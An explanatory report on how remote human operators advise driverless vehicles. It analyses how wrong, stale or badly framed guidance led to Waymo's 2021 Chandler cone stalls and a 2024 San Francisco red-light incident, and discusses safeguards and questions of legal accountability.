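# Wrong guidance from remote operators: how human help can make a driverless vehicle less safe, and how to guard against it

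## How a driverless vehicle asks a person for help

A driverless vehicle is steered, braked and guided through traffic by an automated driving system (ADS), which consists of hardware and software. The ADS cannot interpret some scenes, such as traffic cones that a road crew has set out in an odd pattern, a truck blocking a narrow street, or an object in the lane that might be a rock or an empty bag. Companies that run driverless taxis and trucks therefore employ people at remote centers to look through the vehicle's cameras and send advice. The companies call these people agents, specialists or tacticians. Here, "remote operator" means any of them, and "guidance" means whatever they send to the ADS, whether an answer, a label, a lane, a path or a permission.

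People are good at interpreting unusual scenes, so it makes sense for a driverless vehicle to ask them for help. But remote operators are sometimes wrong, and a vehicle that follows wrong guidance can end up less safe than if it had stayed where it was.

### From the question to the new plan

*Fleet response*, a 2024 explainer from Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo, describes a vehicle approaching a construction site where the cones stand in an unusual pattern. They seem to close one of two lanes, but it is unclear which. The vehicle slows, or stops if the ADS finds no lane it can safely enter, and the ADS sends the remote center a question about which lane the cones close.

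The operator who takes the question has not been following the scene. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, compares the work to a dispatcher advising a human trucker (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Its reply was one of several from companies questioned by US Senator Edward Markey. In Waymo's reply, Ryan McNamara, the company's head of operations and a former Navy pilot, rejected a similar comparison with aircraft dispatchers. A dispatcher follows a flight from start to finish, whereas Waymo's operators do not watch any vehicle continuously. They wait in a pool, take one question of a type they are certified to answer, and return to the pool seconds later.

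The operator's screen shows live feeds from the exterior cameras and a 3D view of what the ADS has detected, so a mismatch between the two can reveal why the software got stuck. The operator can also rewind the feeds to see what happened before the question arrived.

The operator might reply that the cones close the left lane. The exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average, McNamara wrote, and the ADS keeps control of the vehicle throughout. Waymo says that for the vast majority of requests, the scene clears up or the ADS works out the answer before the reply arrives.

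If the reply arrives in time, the ADS checks it against sensor data, traffic rules or safety limits before acting, a step called validation. If it accepts the advice, the ADS replans, moves into the right lane and continues the trip. It may instead reject the advice and stay put. If the vehicle cannot get going again, Waymo sends a roadside crew to fetch it.

### Advice or control

Most of the industry's vocabulary for remote help comes from SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the document behind the familiar levels of driving automation. *J3016* defines remote assistance as information or advice that a person at a distance gives, in response to an event, to a vehicle in driverless operation. It lets the trip continue when the automated driving system (ADS) meets a situation it cannot manage. In remote driving, a remote driver performs in real time part or all of the dynamic driving task,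 or of the fallback when the ADS can no longer perform that task. This includes braking, steering, accelerating and shifting gear.

The dynamic driving task is the moment-to-moment work of driving. *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems* (Bogdoll, Orf and colleagues, 2021) lists its main parts as detecting and responding to objects and events, planning maneuvers, controlling the vehicle's motion, and using lights to make the vehicle conspicuous. When a person gives remote assistance, the automated driving system (ADS) still does all of this. A remote driver, by contrast, can overrule the ADS on steering and speed.

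Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee responsible for SAE's levels of driving automation, gave an example in SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021). A double-parked vehicle blocks the lane, and the only way past is over a double yellow line into the oncoming lane. In remote driving, a person at the fleet center steers the vehicle around with a joystick and has to watch for oncoming traffic. In remote assistance, the person tells the ADS to pass, and the ADS carries out the maneuver and watches for traffic itself. ISO (2025), the international standards body, makes the same distinction in its standard for low-speed driverless vehicles on fixed routes, which allows remote driving only under very limited conditions.

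The line between assisting a vehicle and driving it is less clear than the definitions suggest. Bogdoll and colleagues point out in a footnote that classifying objects is part of the driving task, which the ADS must perform itself, so an operator who tells the ADS what an object is seems to be doing some of the driving. SAE International's own example of remote assistance has this problem. A vehicle stops because an object in its lane appears too large to drive over. The operator sees on camera that it is an empty bag and instructs the vehicle to proceed. Formally, the operator has only advised, but their judgment has replaced the one that made the vehicle stop. If the operator is wrong about the bag, it is not obvious what would stop the vehicle a second time.

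### How much the guidance can change

"Remote assistance" covers everything from a one-word answer to a hand-drawn route. Researchers commonly classify it by how far the human intervenes. *Dynamic Collaborative Path Planning for Remote Assistance of Highly-Automated Vehicles* (2023) describes one such overview, with two groups, assistance and driving. A finer ordering by scope, meaning what the guidance can change in the vehicle's behavior, is more useful for studying errors. The table runs from the narrowest scope to the widest, with examples from Waymo, SAE International, and letters to Markey from Tesla and the shuttle company May Mobility.

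| Kind of guidance | What the operator sends | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answering a question | A choice among answers that the ADS has framed | Waymo: which lane do the cones close? |
| Labelling the scene | A fact about a lane or an object | Waymo: an indication that a lane is closed |
| Approving a proposal | A yes or no to a maneuver that the ADS has worked out | May Mobility: a driving choice outside the vehicle's pre-approved behavior |
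| Choosing a lane | An explicit request to use one lane | Waymo: a lane request |
| Drawing a path | A route through the scene for the ADS to follow | SAE International: a new pathway around road construction |
| Driving | Direct steering, braking or acceleration | Tesla: temporary control at up to 10 mph, as a last resort |

Narrow scope leaves more of the work to the ADS, which gives it more chances to catch a mistake. But if the software picks its lane from the answer about the cones, one wrong word determines the lane as firmly as an explicit lane request would. Narrow scope also means that an operator who can only say "left" or "right" cannot warn of anything else.

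### Why no answer can be safer than a wrong one

While the vehicle at the cones waits, it stands still or creeps forward, and its software treats both lanes as doubtful. This annoys the passenger and the drivers behind, but the designers planned for it. *Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Use Case*, from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC, 2023), starts from this default. When conditions exceed what the automated driving system (ADS) can handle, it brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state, and can request help. Aurora goes further and requires that a truck remain safe even if nobody replies, for example by pulling off the freeway.

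So the vehicle has a planned response if the operator doesn't answer. But a wrong answer removes the uncertainty that was holding the vehicle back and sends it where its own software would not have taken it.

The kind of question vehicles ask makes this worse. AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* describes the consortium's example of construction equipment blocking a lane, with temporary markings leading onto the shoulder. The vehicle normally may not drive on the shoulder, so the ADS asks for confirmation first. May Mobility's operators do something similar when they approve choices outside the pre-approved behavior. In both cases, the operator must decide whether an ordinary rule still applies. An operator who wrongly says "no" delays the vehicle, but wrongly saying "yes" removes the rule's protection while other road users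 still rely on it.

Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, told AutoVision News that frequent calls for help might be a problem for economies of scale but not for safety. He sees more danger in a vehicle that fails to call and is "driving confused without realizing it". A Waymo recall in November 2026 may be an example. The company issued it because its vehicles could enter closed freeway lanes and keep driving in them, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, which does not mention whether the vehicles had asked anyone for help. But a vehicle can also recognize the problem, ask, and get a wrong answer. In that case, Koopman's claim that calls for help are not a safety problem holds only if the ADS, which keeps full responsibility for safety under the consortium's scheme, catches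 the error.

Stopping is not always safe. Waymo has built a tool for a vehicle that has stopped on a high-speed road, in the lane next to the shoulder. A specially trained operator can prompt it to move forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of traffic. Waymo said in February 2026 that nobody had used the tool outside training. For a vehicle stopped in that lane, waiting for a better answer may be the worst option. The case for giving no answer is strongest where the vehicle has stopped out of the way, or in slow traffic where other drivers can see it and go around.

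### Three ways for guidance to be wrong

The simplest fault is a wrong answer. For example, cones might close the left lane while the operator reports that the right lane is closed, perhaps after misreading an image or misjudging what the road crew meant. Waymo's remedies mostly address such mistakes. It withdraws an operator's certificate immediately after a mistake and requires retraining before the operator returns to live work.

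An answer can also be correct when the operator looks but out of date when it reaches the vehicle. The right lane may have been clear, but then a worker moved the cones or a cyclist rode into the gap. Network latency at Waymo is a fraction of a second each way. Most of the delay comes from the operator, who needs time to look, think and reply. In five seconds, someone walking at an ordinary pace covers more than 20 feet. Rewinding the video helps the operator understand the scene, but during the replay the operator is watching earlier footage instead of the live scene.

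The ADS can catch some stale guidance. McNamara pointed to a video in which a Waymo vehicle delays following a suggested path because a cyclist is about to enter it. The sensors detect cyclists well. Cones that a worker has just moved are harder, because the sensors may detect their new positions perfectly while the software still can't reliably tell what they mean, which is why it requested help.

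The last fault is a badly framed question, which can mislead the ADS even when the operator answers correctly. More careful operators would not fix this. Suppose the ADS asks which of two lanes the cones close, and gives the operator one button for each lane. The cones may close both lanes, or neither if the crew has only left them there for the afternoon, but the operator will still pick the button that fits better. Or suppose the ADS asks whether the left lane is open. The operator truthfully says yes, but a worker with a flag is holding back the traffic in that lane.

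Waymo measures its operators by correctness and handling time. It could easily score the truthful answer about the left lane as correct. Pressure to answer quickly makes a reply less likely to be out of date, but it also makes the operator less likely to notice that the question makes no sense.

### Seventy operators and three thousand vehicles

Few companies publish staffing figures, but Waymo did in *Advice, not control* (2026). As of February 17, 2026, about 70 operators were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of about 3,000 vehicles, or one operator for roughly 43 vehicles, though the whole fleet is unlikely to be on the road at once. The vehicles drove over four million miles and gave over 400,000 rides a week, which comes to about 340 miles and 34 rides per hour for each operator on duty. The 70 include a US team that deals with collisions, the police and towing, so fewer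 are available for routine requests, such as questions about traffic cones. About half of Waymo's operators work in the Philippines and the rest in the United States. The fleet had grown to 4,488 vehicles by November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), so the February ratio may not apply to the larger fleet.

These numbers could come from a system that needs help rarely or from one that needs it often but briefly. Waymo has the data to tell which, but it declined to give Markey the number of requests per mile or per trip, calling it a trade secret. None of the seven companies he asked disclosed how often its vehicles request help, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo also withheld its answer about crashes and near misses to which remote assistance had contributed, although it noted that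 it publishes its collision reports to the federal regulator without redactions. Without the number of requests and the number of wrong answers, nobody outside the company can calculate an error rate.

Safety therefore depends heavily on the ADS being able to reject wrong advice. Waymo says the ADS can use advice or reject it, and the other companies made similar statements to the Senate. Waymo also says it confirms in every software release that the system performs as designed. In 2025 it had TÜV SÜD, a certification company, audit the program. The auditors examined training, daily practice, and whether the work counts as remote assistance rather than remote driving. Waymo's summary of the audit mentions no trial in which someone deliberately sent the vehicles wrong guidance.

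The ADS also needs a reason to reject an operator's suggestion. Its sensors provide one when a cyclist is in the suggested path, but they may not when the operator names the wrong lane, because the ADS asked for help only after its sensors and software had failed to determine which lane the cones closed. The incidents in Chandler, San Francisco and Austin test Waymo's claim on this point.

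## The coned-off lane in Chandler, Arizona, 2021

In May 2021, a driverless Waymo minivan carrying one passenger stalled several times among traffic cones in Chandler, Arizona. Waymo later admitted that a remote operator had given it incorrect guidance. The passenger, Joel Johnson, filmed the ride for his YouTube channel and left the whole delay in the video, so outsiders can check most of what happened on the road, but not the communication between the operator and the ADS.

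### Twenty minutes among the cones

The trouble starts 12 minutes and 30 seconds into the video, according to Autoblog (2021). The van had stopped on a side street, waiting to turn right onto a four-lane road. Cones closed the road's right-hand lane, but the left-hand lane was open. Jalopnik's *Watch A Waymo AV Get Freaked Out By Traffic Cones, Block Traffic* pointed out that the cabin screen showed the cones clearly, so the sensors had detected them, but the van stayed where it was.

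A support agent spoke to Johnson over the van's speakers, and within about a minute Waymo dispatched a roadside crew. Vice's *Waymo Self-Driving Car Gets Stuck by Cones, Drives Away From Assistance* gives the best timings for what followed. After about four minutes, the van made the turn, moved slowly into the open left lane, and stopped across the line between the two lanes. About four minutes later, it reversed slightly and blocked the open lane completely. Less than a minute later, construction workers picked up the cones, but the van still did not move.

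A few minutes later the van pulled away while the agent was telling Johnson that help was coming. "Are we moving?" she asked, according to the CNN Business account that ABC17 News carried as *Traffic cones confused a Waymo self-driving car. Then things got worse*. After about a minute the van reached more cones and stopped again. Johnson told the agent that the crew had better hurry. As the human driver approached, the van drove off again for a short distance. Waymo then disabled it, and the driver got in and took Johnson to his destination, about 20 minutes late.

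Reports disagree about how close the crew was when the van first drove away. The BBC reported in *Waymo self-driving taxi confused by traffic cones flees help* that the crew had just arrived. CNN Business reported that the crew arrived only at the later stop. Brad Templeton, who criticized Waymo's handling of the ride in *Waymo Performs Embarrassingly In Construction Cone Situation* (2021), wrote that the van left twice just as the rescue driver was about to get in. When a reader asked where the video shows this, he cited Johnson's comments and a rescue car passing in the opposite lane, and said the driver appears only at the third attempt.

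The van's movements also disrupted the rescue, because Waymo stopped counting the van as stranded once it moved. Partway through, the agent discovered that she no longer had a crew assigned and had to request one again, as CleanTechnica's *Waymo Self-Driving Taxi Goes Rogue, Blocking Traffic & Evading Capture* (2021) recounts. She told Johnson that crews do not follow individual vehicles and usually wait two to five miles away.

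### What Waymo admitted and what it kept to itself

Waymo told Johnson in a statement that the van had detected an unusual situation in an extended work zone and sent a request for information to a remote specialist. According to Waymo, the remote team then "provided incorrect guidance", which made it hard for the van to resume its route. Waymo told CNN Business that an employee's guidance to revise the van's trajectory had been "improper", but declined to elaborate.

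Waymo did not disclose what the guidance was, when the operator sent it, or whether anyone tried to correct it. The company said it had improved its "operational process" but gave no details. The only clue to the content of the guidance is the mention of a trajectory, but a lane label, a lane request or a drawn path could each revise a trajectory, and Waymo lets its operators send all three.

The admission is hard to reconcile with what Waymo had published six months earlier. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes operators whose answers confirm what the ADS is seeing, add context, and help it better understand what it has already detected. In Chandler the ADS had detected the cones, and by Waymo's own account the operator's input then made things worse.

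Templeton guessed at what the operator had told the van. The operator may have said that the cones were not there, or that the road had only one lane. The mistake may also have come earlier, since the van had taken a strange detour before it reached the cones. That guess is weak, because Johnson complained in the video that Waymo's vans often took odd shortcuts through neighborhoods. Templeton also thought that one bad instruction, never corrected, might have caused every later stall. In a reply to a reader, he wrote that, according to Waymo, the van relied very strongly on its operator's instructions and had trouble when what it detected made them impossible to follow. Waymo claimed less in its statement to Johnson.

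Waymo claims that the ADS can reject bad advice. Even without further detail, the admission that the guidance made the route harder to resume implies that the ADS accepted at least some of that guidance.

### Was the van safe?

Waymo said that its system "operated the vehicle safely until Roadside Assistance arrived". Templeton disagreed because the van blocked part or all of a lane for long periods, and other drivers had to go around it through the work zone or the oncoming lane. CNN Business likewise reported drivers crossing a double yellow line. The rescue driver had to walk in traffic to reach the van. When Templeton's article appeared, Waymo had nothing to add to its statement that the vehicle had remained safe and that a remote operator had made an error.

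Vice was closer to Waymo's view, arguing that the ride never put Johnson in much danger and that a van blocking a lane was no different from a broken-down car with its hazard lights on. More aggressive software might have tried something dangerous at the cones and hurt someone. Johnson kept riding with Waymo and told reporters he still felt safe.

Jalopnik reported one near miss, in which the van braked suddenly to avoid hitting a car passing on its left. The braking supports Waymo's claim about collision avoidance, but the van's positions still created risks for other people.

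The van would have done better to stay on the side street until the crew came. At least one car managed to get around it while it waited there, but once it had turned, it was obstructing a four-lane road. Nobody outside Waymo can say whether the operator's guidance prompted the turn or only disrupted what the van did afterward.

### How one wrong label can block every lane

Waymo never disclosed the guidance, so the following example is hypothetical and may not match what its software did. It shows how a single wrong answer could cause repeated stalls.

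Suppose a vehicle is waiting to turn right onto a road with two lanes in its direction. Cones close the right lane. The ADS prompts the remote operator to identify the closed lane, and the operator answers "left". The ADS then labels the left lane closed and the right lane open. Its planner, the part of the software that chooses a path, must then combine these labels with what the sensors detect.

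| Lane | True state | Operator's label | What the sensors detect | Planner's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Open | Closed | Empty road | Blocked, because of the label |
| Right | Closed | Open | Cones | Blocked, because of the cones |
| Oncoming | For opposing traffic only | None | Approaching cars | Blocked, because of traffic rules |

The planner has no route left, so the vehicle stalls. A correct label would have given the planner one good lane, and even with no label it would have had two doubtful ones.

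Validating the operator's answer against sensor data does not help here, and may even be part of the cause. The ADS can detect cones in the right lane and reject the claim that it is open, but it cannot rule out that the left lane is closed, because an empty lane may well be closed. A lane-by-lane check therefore catches only the error about the right lane. If the cones contradict what the operator said about that lane, the operator has probably mixed up the two, so it would be safer for the ADS to discard the whole answer and ask again.

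The label keeps causing problems as long as the ADS keeps it. The vehicle may find a gap between two cones, start into the right lane and stop at the next cone, straddling the two lanes. If workers then clear that stretch, the planner has an open right lane and the vehicle drives on until it meets more cones. This looks a lot like the Chandler ride. But other mistakes could produce similar behavior, including those Templeton imagined, and the example does not explain why Johnson's van stood still for minutes after the workers had cleared its way.

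A mistake like this is also hard to spot later. Templeton observed that at intersections, the cones in Chandler made it clear which lane was closed. Farther along, a viewer could see only two lanes with an occasional cone on the line between them. An operator who joined at the second stall would have had to go back through the video to understand the layout. Johnson already knew it because he had watched the van approach the turn. Templeton thought Waymo should have had a way to ask him, and that the software should have taken into account which lane other drivers were using.

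### Sending the label to other vehicles

If only one vehicle uses the wrong label, the error is confined to that vehicle. But a company might reasonably send the label to every vehicle heading for the same road, so that operators don't have to answer the same question dozens of times a day. A vehicle that already has an answer is less likely to request help, so the wrong label would reach more vehicles while fewer operators looked at the cones.

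In 2017, Nissan showed a proposed system of this kind, Seamless Autonomous Mobility (SAM), based on NASA software for supervising robots. A remote operator, whom Nissan calls a mobility manager, draws a virtual lane around an obstruction for the vehicle to follow. According to Nissan's *Seamless Autonomous Mobility*, the system stores the location and the solution in the cloud and sends them to the entire fleet, so other vehicles can avoid the spot or drive through it with less help. Nissan's archived technology page on SAM also describes sending the operator's solution to other vehicles.

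Nissan's own example shows how reusing guidance could go wrong. Police at an accident are waving cars across a double yellow line and against the traffic lights. The operator draws a lane around the accident, waits for an officer's signal and releases the vehicle. That guidance is correct for the first vehicle, but if a second vehicle reused it after the police had left, the drawn lane would lead it through a red light on the wrong side of the road. Nissan does not mention how long such guidance remains valid or who can withdraw it.

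SAM was a concept, and the robotaxi companies' accounts of fleet-wide updates do not describe sharing an operator's answer with other vehicles. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary, sent map updates about changes such as construction to every vehicle within minutes, according to VentureBeat (2019). Waymo (2020) wrote that it tests and verifies a map before sharing it with the fleet. During a power outage in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo directed its whole fleet to pull over and park, and then began sending vehicles more information about regional outages, as it explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Waymo can clearly reach all its vehicles at once, but its explainer on remote help does not mention whether an operator's answer about cones ever goes to more than one.

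Shared software already makes vehicles repeat the same mistake without any operator involved. On May 18, 2026, seven Waymo vehicles drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. They did so because the ADS gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, according to the recall notice quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*. A shared label could spread an operator's mistake in the same way, and much faster than a software release.

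### Giving a label an end and an owner

The simplest guard is to give each label an expiry time. Workers in Chandler removed some of the cones within about ten minutes of the van's first stop, so even a correct label might have been out of date before the ride ended. When a label expires, the ADS should treat the situation as uncertain again and request help if needed. It should not treat a lane as open just because a label marking it closed has expired.

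A label also needs a bounded area, ideally no larger than the stretch of road the operator could see. In the hypothetical, if the label had ended at the first block, the vehicle could have sent a new request at the next set of cones. However, the intersection may have given the clearest view of the closure, and the next operator would not have that view. Saving the images from the intersection with the label would solve most of that problem.

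The evidence used to remove a label also matters. Waymo's dispatch system labeled the van "stranded" and dropped the label as soon as the van moved. Templeton called this a mistake, because the van was still in a long work zone and likely to get stuck again. He argued that a dispatched crew should keep going until someone confirms the problem is fully solved. The same applies to lane labels. A few yards of progress does not prove the guidance was right, and a second stall soon after the vehicle acts on it is a good reason to suspect it was wrong.

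To correct a bad label, the company needs a record of where it came from. *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023) describes a prototype workstation for remote operators that keeps this kind of record. The operator takes responsibility for an incident by clicking to accept it, then says whether the vehicle can proceed and checks the prerequisites in a separate window. The system makes an entry in the operating log. For a lane label, a useful entry would include the operator, the question, the time, the images on the screen and every vehicle that received the label.

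That last item makes reversal possible. Templeton recommended that companies make it easy to isolate and reverse an operator's instructions when they cause more problems, and have other operators review them. Even after the label was deleted from a database, each vehicle that had received it would have to drop its copy and plan again, and one that had already entered the wrong lane would need help getting out. Reversal is easier if the ADS keeps the operator's statement separate from its own observations. In prototypes that let operators edit the vehicle's picture of the scene, an edit that overwrites a detection may leave nothing to restore.

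A second operator should look at the scene before seeing the first operator's answer, which could influence what the second one sees. How much this helps depends on how often two people make the same mistake. A second review also takes time, which is scarce when many vehicles request help at once. In the San Francisco outage, Waymo's vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals in one day, and a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog that delayed replies, according to a company statement quoted by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Reviewing every answer would have roughly doubled the operators' work. Reviewing guidance only when a vehicle stalls after receiving it would add much less work, and in Chandler it would have brought in a second person after the van's first failed turn.

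### Holding the vehicle until staff arrive

None of these guards would have stopped the van from driving off as its rescuers approached. Bryant Walker Smith, who studies autonomous vehicles at the University of South Carolina, told CNN Business that he was surprised Waymo never commanded the van to halt. He saw poor coordination between the van's system, the support agent on the line and the crew on the road. The agent asked whether the van was moving, which supports his view, because she was apparently finding out from the passenger's end of the call.

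Templeton's account differs slightly. He wrote that a signal did freeze the van and unlock its doors, but only when the driver was about to get in. If he is right, Waymo had a hold command and used it too late.

When to freeze the vehicle is harder to settle than the criticism suggests. Templeton at one point recommends freezing it when the crew is within a minute or two, but in his summary he recommends locking it against unapproved moves until the crew arrives. A crew two to five miles away needs about four to ten minutes at 30 mph. If Waymo had frozen the van as soon as it dispatched the crew, the van would have waited on the side street, where cars could get past. If Waymo had frozen it after the turn, the van would have blocked a busy lane until the crew arrived, even after the workers had cleared the cones in front of it.

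So the vehicle should first reach a safe place, if it can. Templeton wanted operators to guide it there in small steps. He suggested that the edge of the work zone, where the cones were about to come down, would have been a better place to stop than a live lane. He would also have allowed remote driving as an exception in a case like this, because he judged it less risky than what happened. Once the vehicle is in a safe place, a hold should prevent the ADS from resuming the trip, and only a person who has checked where the crew is should be able to release the hold.

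Waymo's help page for riders now describes how support staff tell the rider whether the car can continue on its own and send a roadside crew if it cannot. It would make sense to start the hold when staff decide that the car cannot continue. An operator can still mistakenly immobilize a car that could have cleared the road by itself, so the hold needs an exception that lets the car make way for an ambulance or move away from immediate danger.

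## The red light in San Francisco, 2024

One morning in January 2024, a driverless Waymo car in San Francisco started moving while its light was red. A moped was approaching on the cross street, and its rider braked and fell. Waymo blamed a remote operator, according to a press report two months later. The wrong guidance sent the car toward a rider who had no reason to expect it, whereas in Chandler it had mostly left a van in other drivers' way.

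### The fall on the wet road

The most detailed account is *Report 30270-6981* (2024), a crash report that Waymo wrote for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. At 10:52 a.m., a Jaguar with its automated driving system (ADS) engaged and a passenger on board was waiting at an intersection, facing north. It started forward against the red light. As it entered the intersection, the ADS detected a moped heading east and braked. The rider braked too, fell on the wet road and slid to a stop in front of the car, which was stationary by then. Neither the moped nor the rider touched the car, and nobody reported an injury.

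The narrative opens with the rider losing control and mentions the red light only afterward. It does not explain why the car moved or give the color of the moped's light. Koopman writes in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* that the moped's light was green.

Brad Templeton, who had also analyzed the Chandler ride, wrote in Forbes in March 2024 that the car ran the light because of "an incorrect command from a remote operator, as reported by Waymo". Koopman quotes this passage in *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI* and uses the event in an argument about responsibility. Templeton's account is second-hand, but it comes from Waymo, which holds the logs. Blaming an operator also suits Waymo better than blaming the software, which is its product.

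### An operator missing from the crash data

Nothing in the crash report points to a remote operator. It lists the type of driver or operator as "None", which is consistent with Waymo's position that its remote staff do not operate the car. The public copy of the narrative has a few gaps, mostly in place of dates and street names. Readers can still follow the whole event, but the narrative may omit the cause.

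The coded entries are even less helpful. They list the car as "Stopped", at 0 mph, and the other party as a motorcycle. A researcher who used only those entries would not learn about the red light or the remote operator.

Waymo filed the report because the passenger said the moped might be damaged. If the rider had stayed upright, there might be no report, and there would almost certainly be none if the car had run the same light at an empty intersection. The crash data can therefore capture a wrong answer only if it leads to a crash or something close to one, and even then a reader may not be able to recognize it.

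NHTSA itself has not been able to rely on company filings alone. When it opened an investigation of Waymo in May 2024, it had learned from publicly available reports of some incidents, including cars driving in opposing lanes near oncoming traffic. The investigation started with 22 incidents, and NHTSA later sent Waymo a list with nine more.

Markey asked the seven companies for every crash or near miss to which remote assistance had contributed. Motional said it had had none. May Mobility referred him to NHTSA's crash data. Zoox wrote that its crash reports would show, where applicable, whether its remote staff had played a role. Zoox may well write fuller narratives than Waymo did in 2024, but the San Francisco report shows that a referral to the crash data doesn't answer Markey's question. Markey's office concluded that an incident with a school bus in Austin casts doubt on the companies'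 assurances that their software ignores dangerous advice. Its report does not mention the red light incident, which had raised the same doubt two years earlier.

It isn't clear how many red-light errors are publicly known. Axios' *Future of Mobility* summarizes an article by Missy Cummings, who draws lessons for driverless cars from the early days of military drones. She describes a Waymo operator who told a car to turn left when the light looked yellow on the video feed but had already turned red. This could be the San Francisco event or a different one. The crash report describes a stationary car moving forward and doesn't mention a turn.

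Cummings blames the time lag. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for its US centers and 250 for those abroad. With those delays, the feed would still show yellow for at most a quarter of a second after the light turned red. So either the operator looked during that quarter second, the connection was much slower than usual, or the light changed while the operator was deciding.

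The companies already collect most of the data a proper count would need. In their letters to Senator Edward J. Markey, Waymo says it logs every interaction between an operator and a vehicle, Aurora says it records each session under the operator's user ID, and May Mobility says it records every operator's proposal in the vehicle's log. A regulator could require companies to match crash times against those logs and flag any crash within, say, a minute of an operator's reply. To count near misses, a company could check a sample of operators' answers about traffic lights against the recorded video and publish how many were wrong. Markey's office has announced a bill with reporting requirements for remote assistance.

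### One check held and another gave way

An operator wrongly told the car to go, and it entered the intersection against the red light. It then braked for the moped, so its collision avoidance worked despite the guidance.

The reason for the failure depends on what the ADS had asked the operator, which Waymo has not made public. Perhaps a truck or the glare of the sun hid the light, the ADS asked for its color, and the operator answered "green". The ADS would then have had no reading of its own to compare with the answer. Or the ADS may have detected the red light, but the car had waited so long that the operator assumed the signal was broken and told the car to proceed. In that case the ADS had the right reading but followed the operator instead. The operator may also have been looking at something else, such as a blocked lane, and approved a path without thinking about the signal. Better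 perception would help most in the first case. In the other two, the ADS would need a stricter rule about when an operator may overrule a red light.

Engineers try to catch such mistakes with layered validation, a series of checks, each of which can stop guidance that the earlier ones let through. The table shows how a simple version would handle an operator who says "green" when the light is red.

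| Layer | What the ADS compares | Can it catch the false "green"? |
|---|---|---|
| Freshness | The age of the answer with a time limit | Only if the operator's view was out of date |
| Scene | The answer with what the sensors detect | Only if the ADS can read the light itself |
| Traffic rules | The planned move with the signal, signs and markings | No, if the color of the signal comes from the operator |
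| Collision | The planned path with people and objects nearby | No, but it can stop the car once someone is at risk |

The weak point is the check against traffic rules, which lets the car enter the intersection only if the light is green. If the ADS takes the color from the operator, this check cannot catch the operator's mistake. When the operator wrongly reports a green light, the ADS applies the rule correctly and lets the car go.

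Suppose, using invented numbers, that operators wrongly answer "green" once in 1,000 questions. An independent check of the signal misses one in 100 of those errors, and collision avoidance fails in one in 100 of the cases the check misses. The chance of a collision is then one in 10 million per question. If the signal check relies on the operator's answer, it misses every error, and the chance rises to one in 100,000, even though the car has the same number of safety layers.

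Collision avoidance cannot make up for a missed red light, because it responds only to what is in the way now. The intersection may be empty while a driver with the right of way is still half a block away or hidden behind a bus. By the time the moped counted as an obstacle, the car was already in the intersection.

The car never touched the moped, but the rider had to brake hard on a wet road, presumably because of the car, and fell. A car can therefore cause someone else to crash even if it stops in time to avoid a collision. Traffic lights exist partly so that people with a green light don't have to make emergency stops. At 25 mph, a moped covers about 37 feet every second, and a rider needs a good part of a second to react.

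A reader who commented on Koopman's essay defended roughly this division of labor, suggesting that an operator might override "comfort driving rules" as long as the vehicle keeps its core rules against collisions. That is reasonable for a double-parked truck on a quiet street, but stopping at a red light is hardly a comfort rule. Most of the companies' examples don't involve this problem because they concern obstacles. In their letters to Markey, Waymo's example of a delayed suggestion involves a cyclist, and Motional's example of a safety risk is an object in the planned path.

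Collision avoidance also worked in San Francisco because the operator's answer did not concern the moped. If the operator is asked about an object, collision avoidance may depend on the answer too. Koopman imagines a tired, badly paid operator who tells a robotaxi that the light is green and that the shape in the crosswalk is only a shadow. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, should still detect a pedestrian, but the detection protects the pedestrian only if no later step can override it. Koopman points out that a Cruise robotaxi hit a city bus that its lidar had detected, apparently because software that relied on the cameras overrode the lidar.

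The ADS could look for independent evidence about the signal before it moves. Steady cross traffic at normal speed suggests that the other street has the green light, as does a moped that approaches without slowing down. This evidence isn't conclusive, because people run red lights, and on quiet streets there is no traffic to observe. But if the operator says the light is green and the cross traffic suggests it is red, the car is only briefly delayed by waiting for another cycle.

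### From a tram driver's pedals to a click

Koopman argues that the person who clicks "green" is in effect driving, whatever the company calls the job. He starts with a kind of tram on public roads that steers itself along a painted line or buried wire, so the only driving left is stopping and going at traffic lights. He then changes the job a little at a time.

1. A driver sits on board with an accelerator and a brake. The driver mistakes a red light for green, accelerates and hits someone. Nobody doubts who is responsible.
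2. The driver moves to a remote center and works from a video feed with the same controls.
3. Two buttons on a touch screen, "stop" and "go", replace the pedals.
4. Software handles most lights. The driver watches and presses a button when the software gets one wrong.
5. The software learns to notice when it is unsure of a color. It stops the vehicle and asks, "Is this light green or red?"
6. The software becomes so reliable that nobody has to watch anymore. The drivers now sit in a call center and connect only when a vehicle asks. Their clicks go into a machine-learning system, which has learned to move the vehicle practically every time someone presses "go".
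7. The company renames the drivers "remote assistants" and announces that they only give advice. It changes nothing in the software.

If the first driver was responsible for running the light, Koopman finds no point on the path where that responsibility obviously ended, apart from the company's claim. He thinks anyone whose "advice" is very likely to change a vehicle's behavior in a way that affects safety owes other road users a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm them.

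For an injured person, this decides what kind of lawsuit is possible. Someone hit by a careless driver can sue for negligence, and the claim can extend to the driver's employer. If only a machine was driving, the victim has to bring a product liability case and prove the product was defective, which Koopman describes as more expensive and harder to win. He calls this "laundering" in his title because the software passes on a person's mistake as its own decision, so that legally no human has been negligent.

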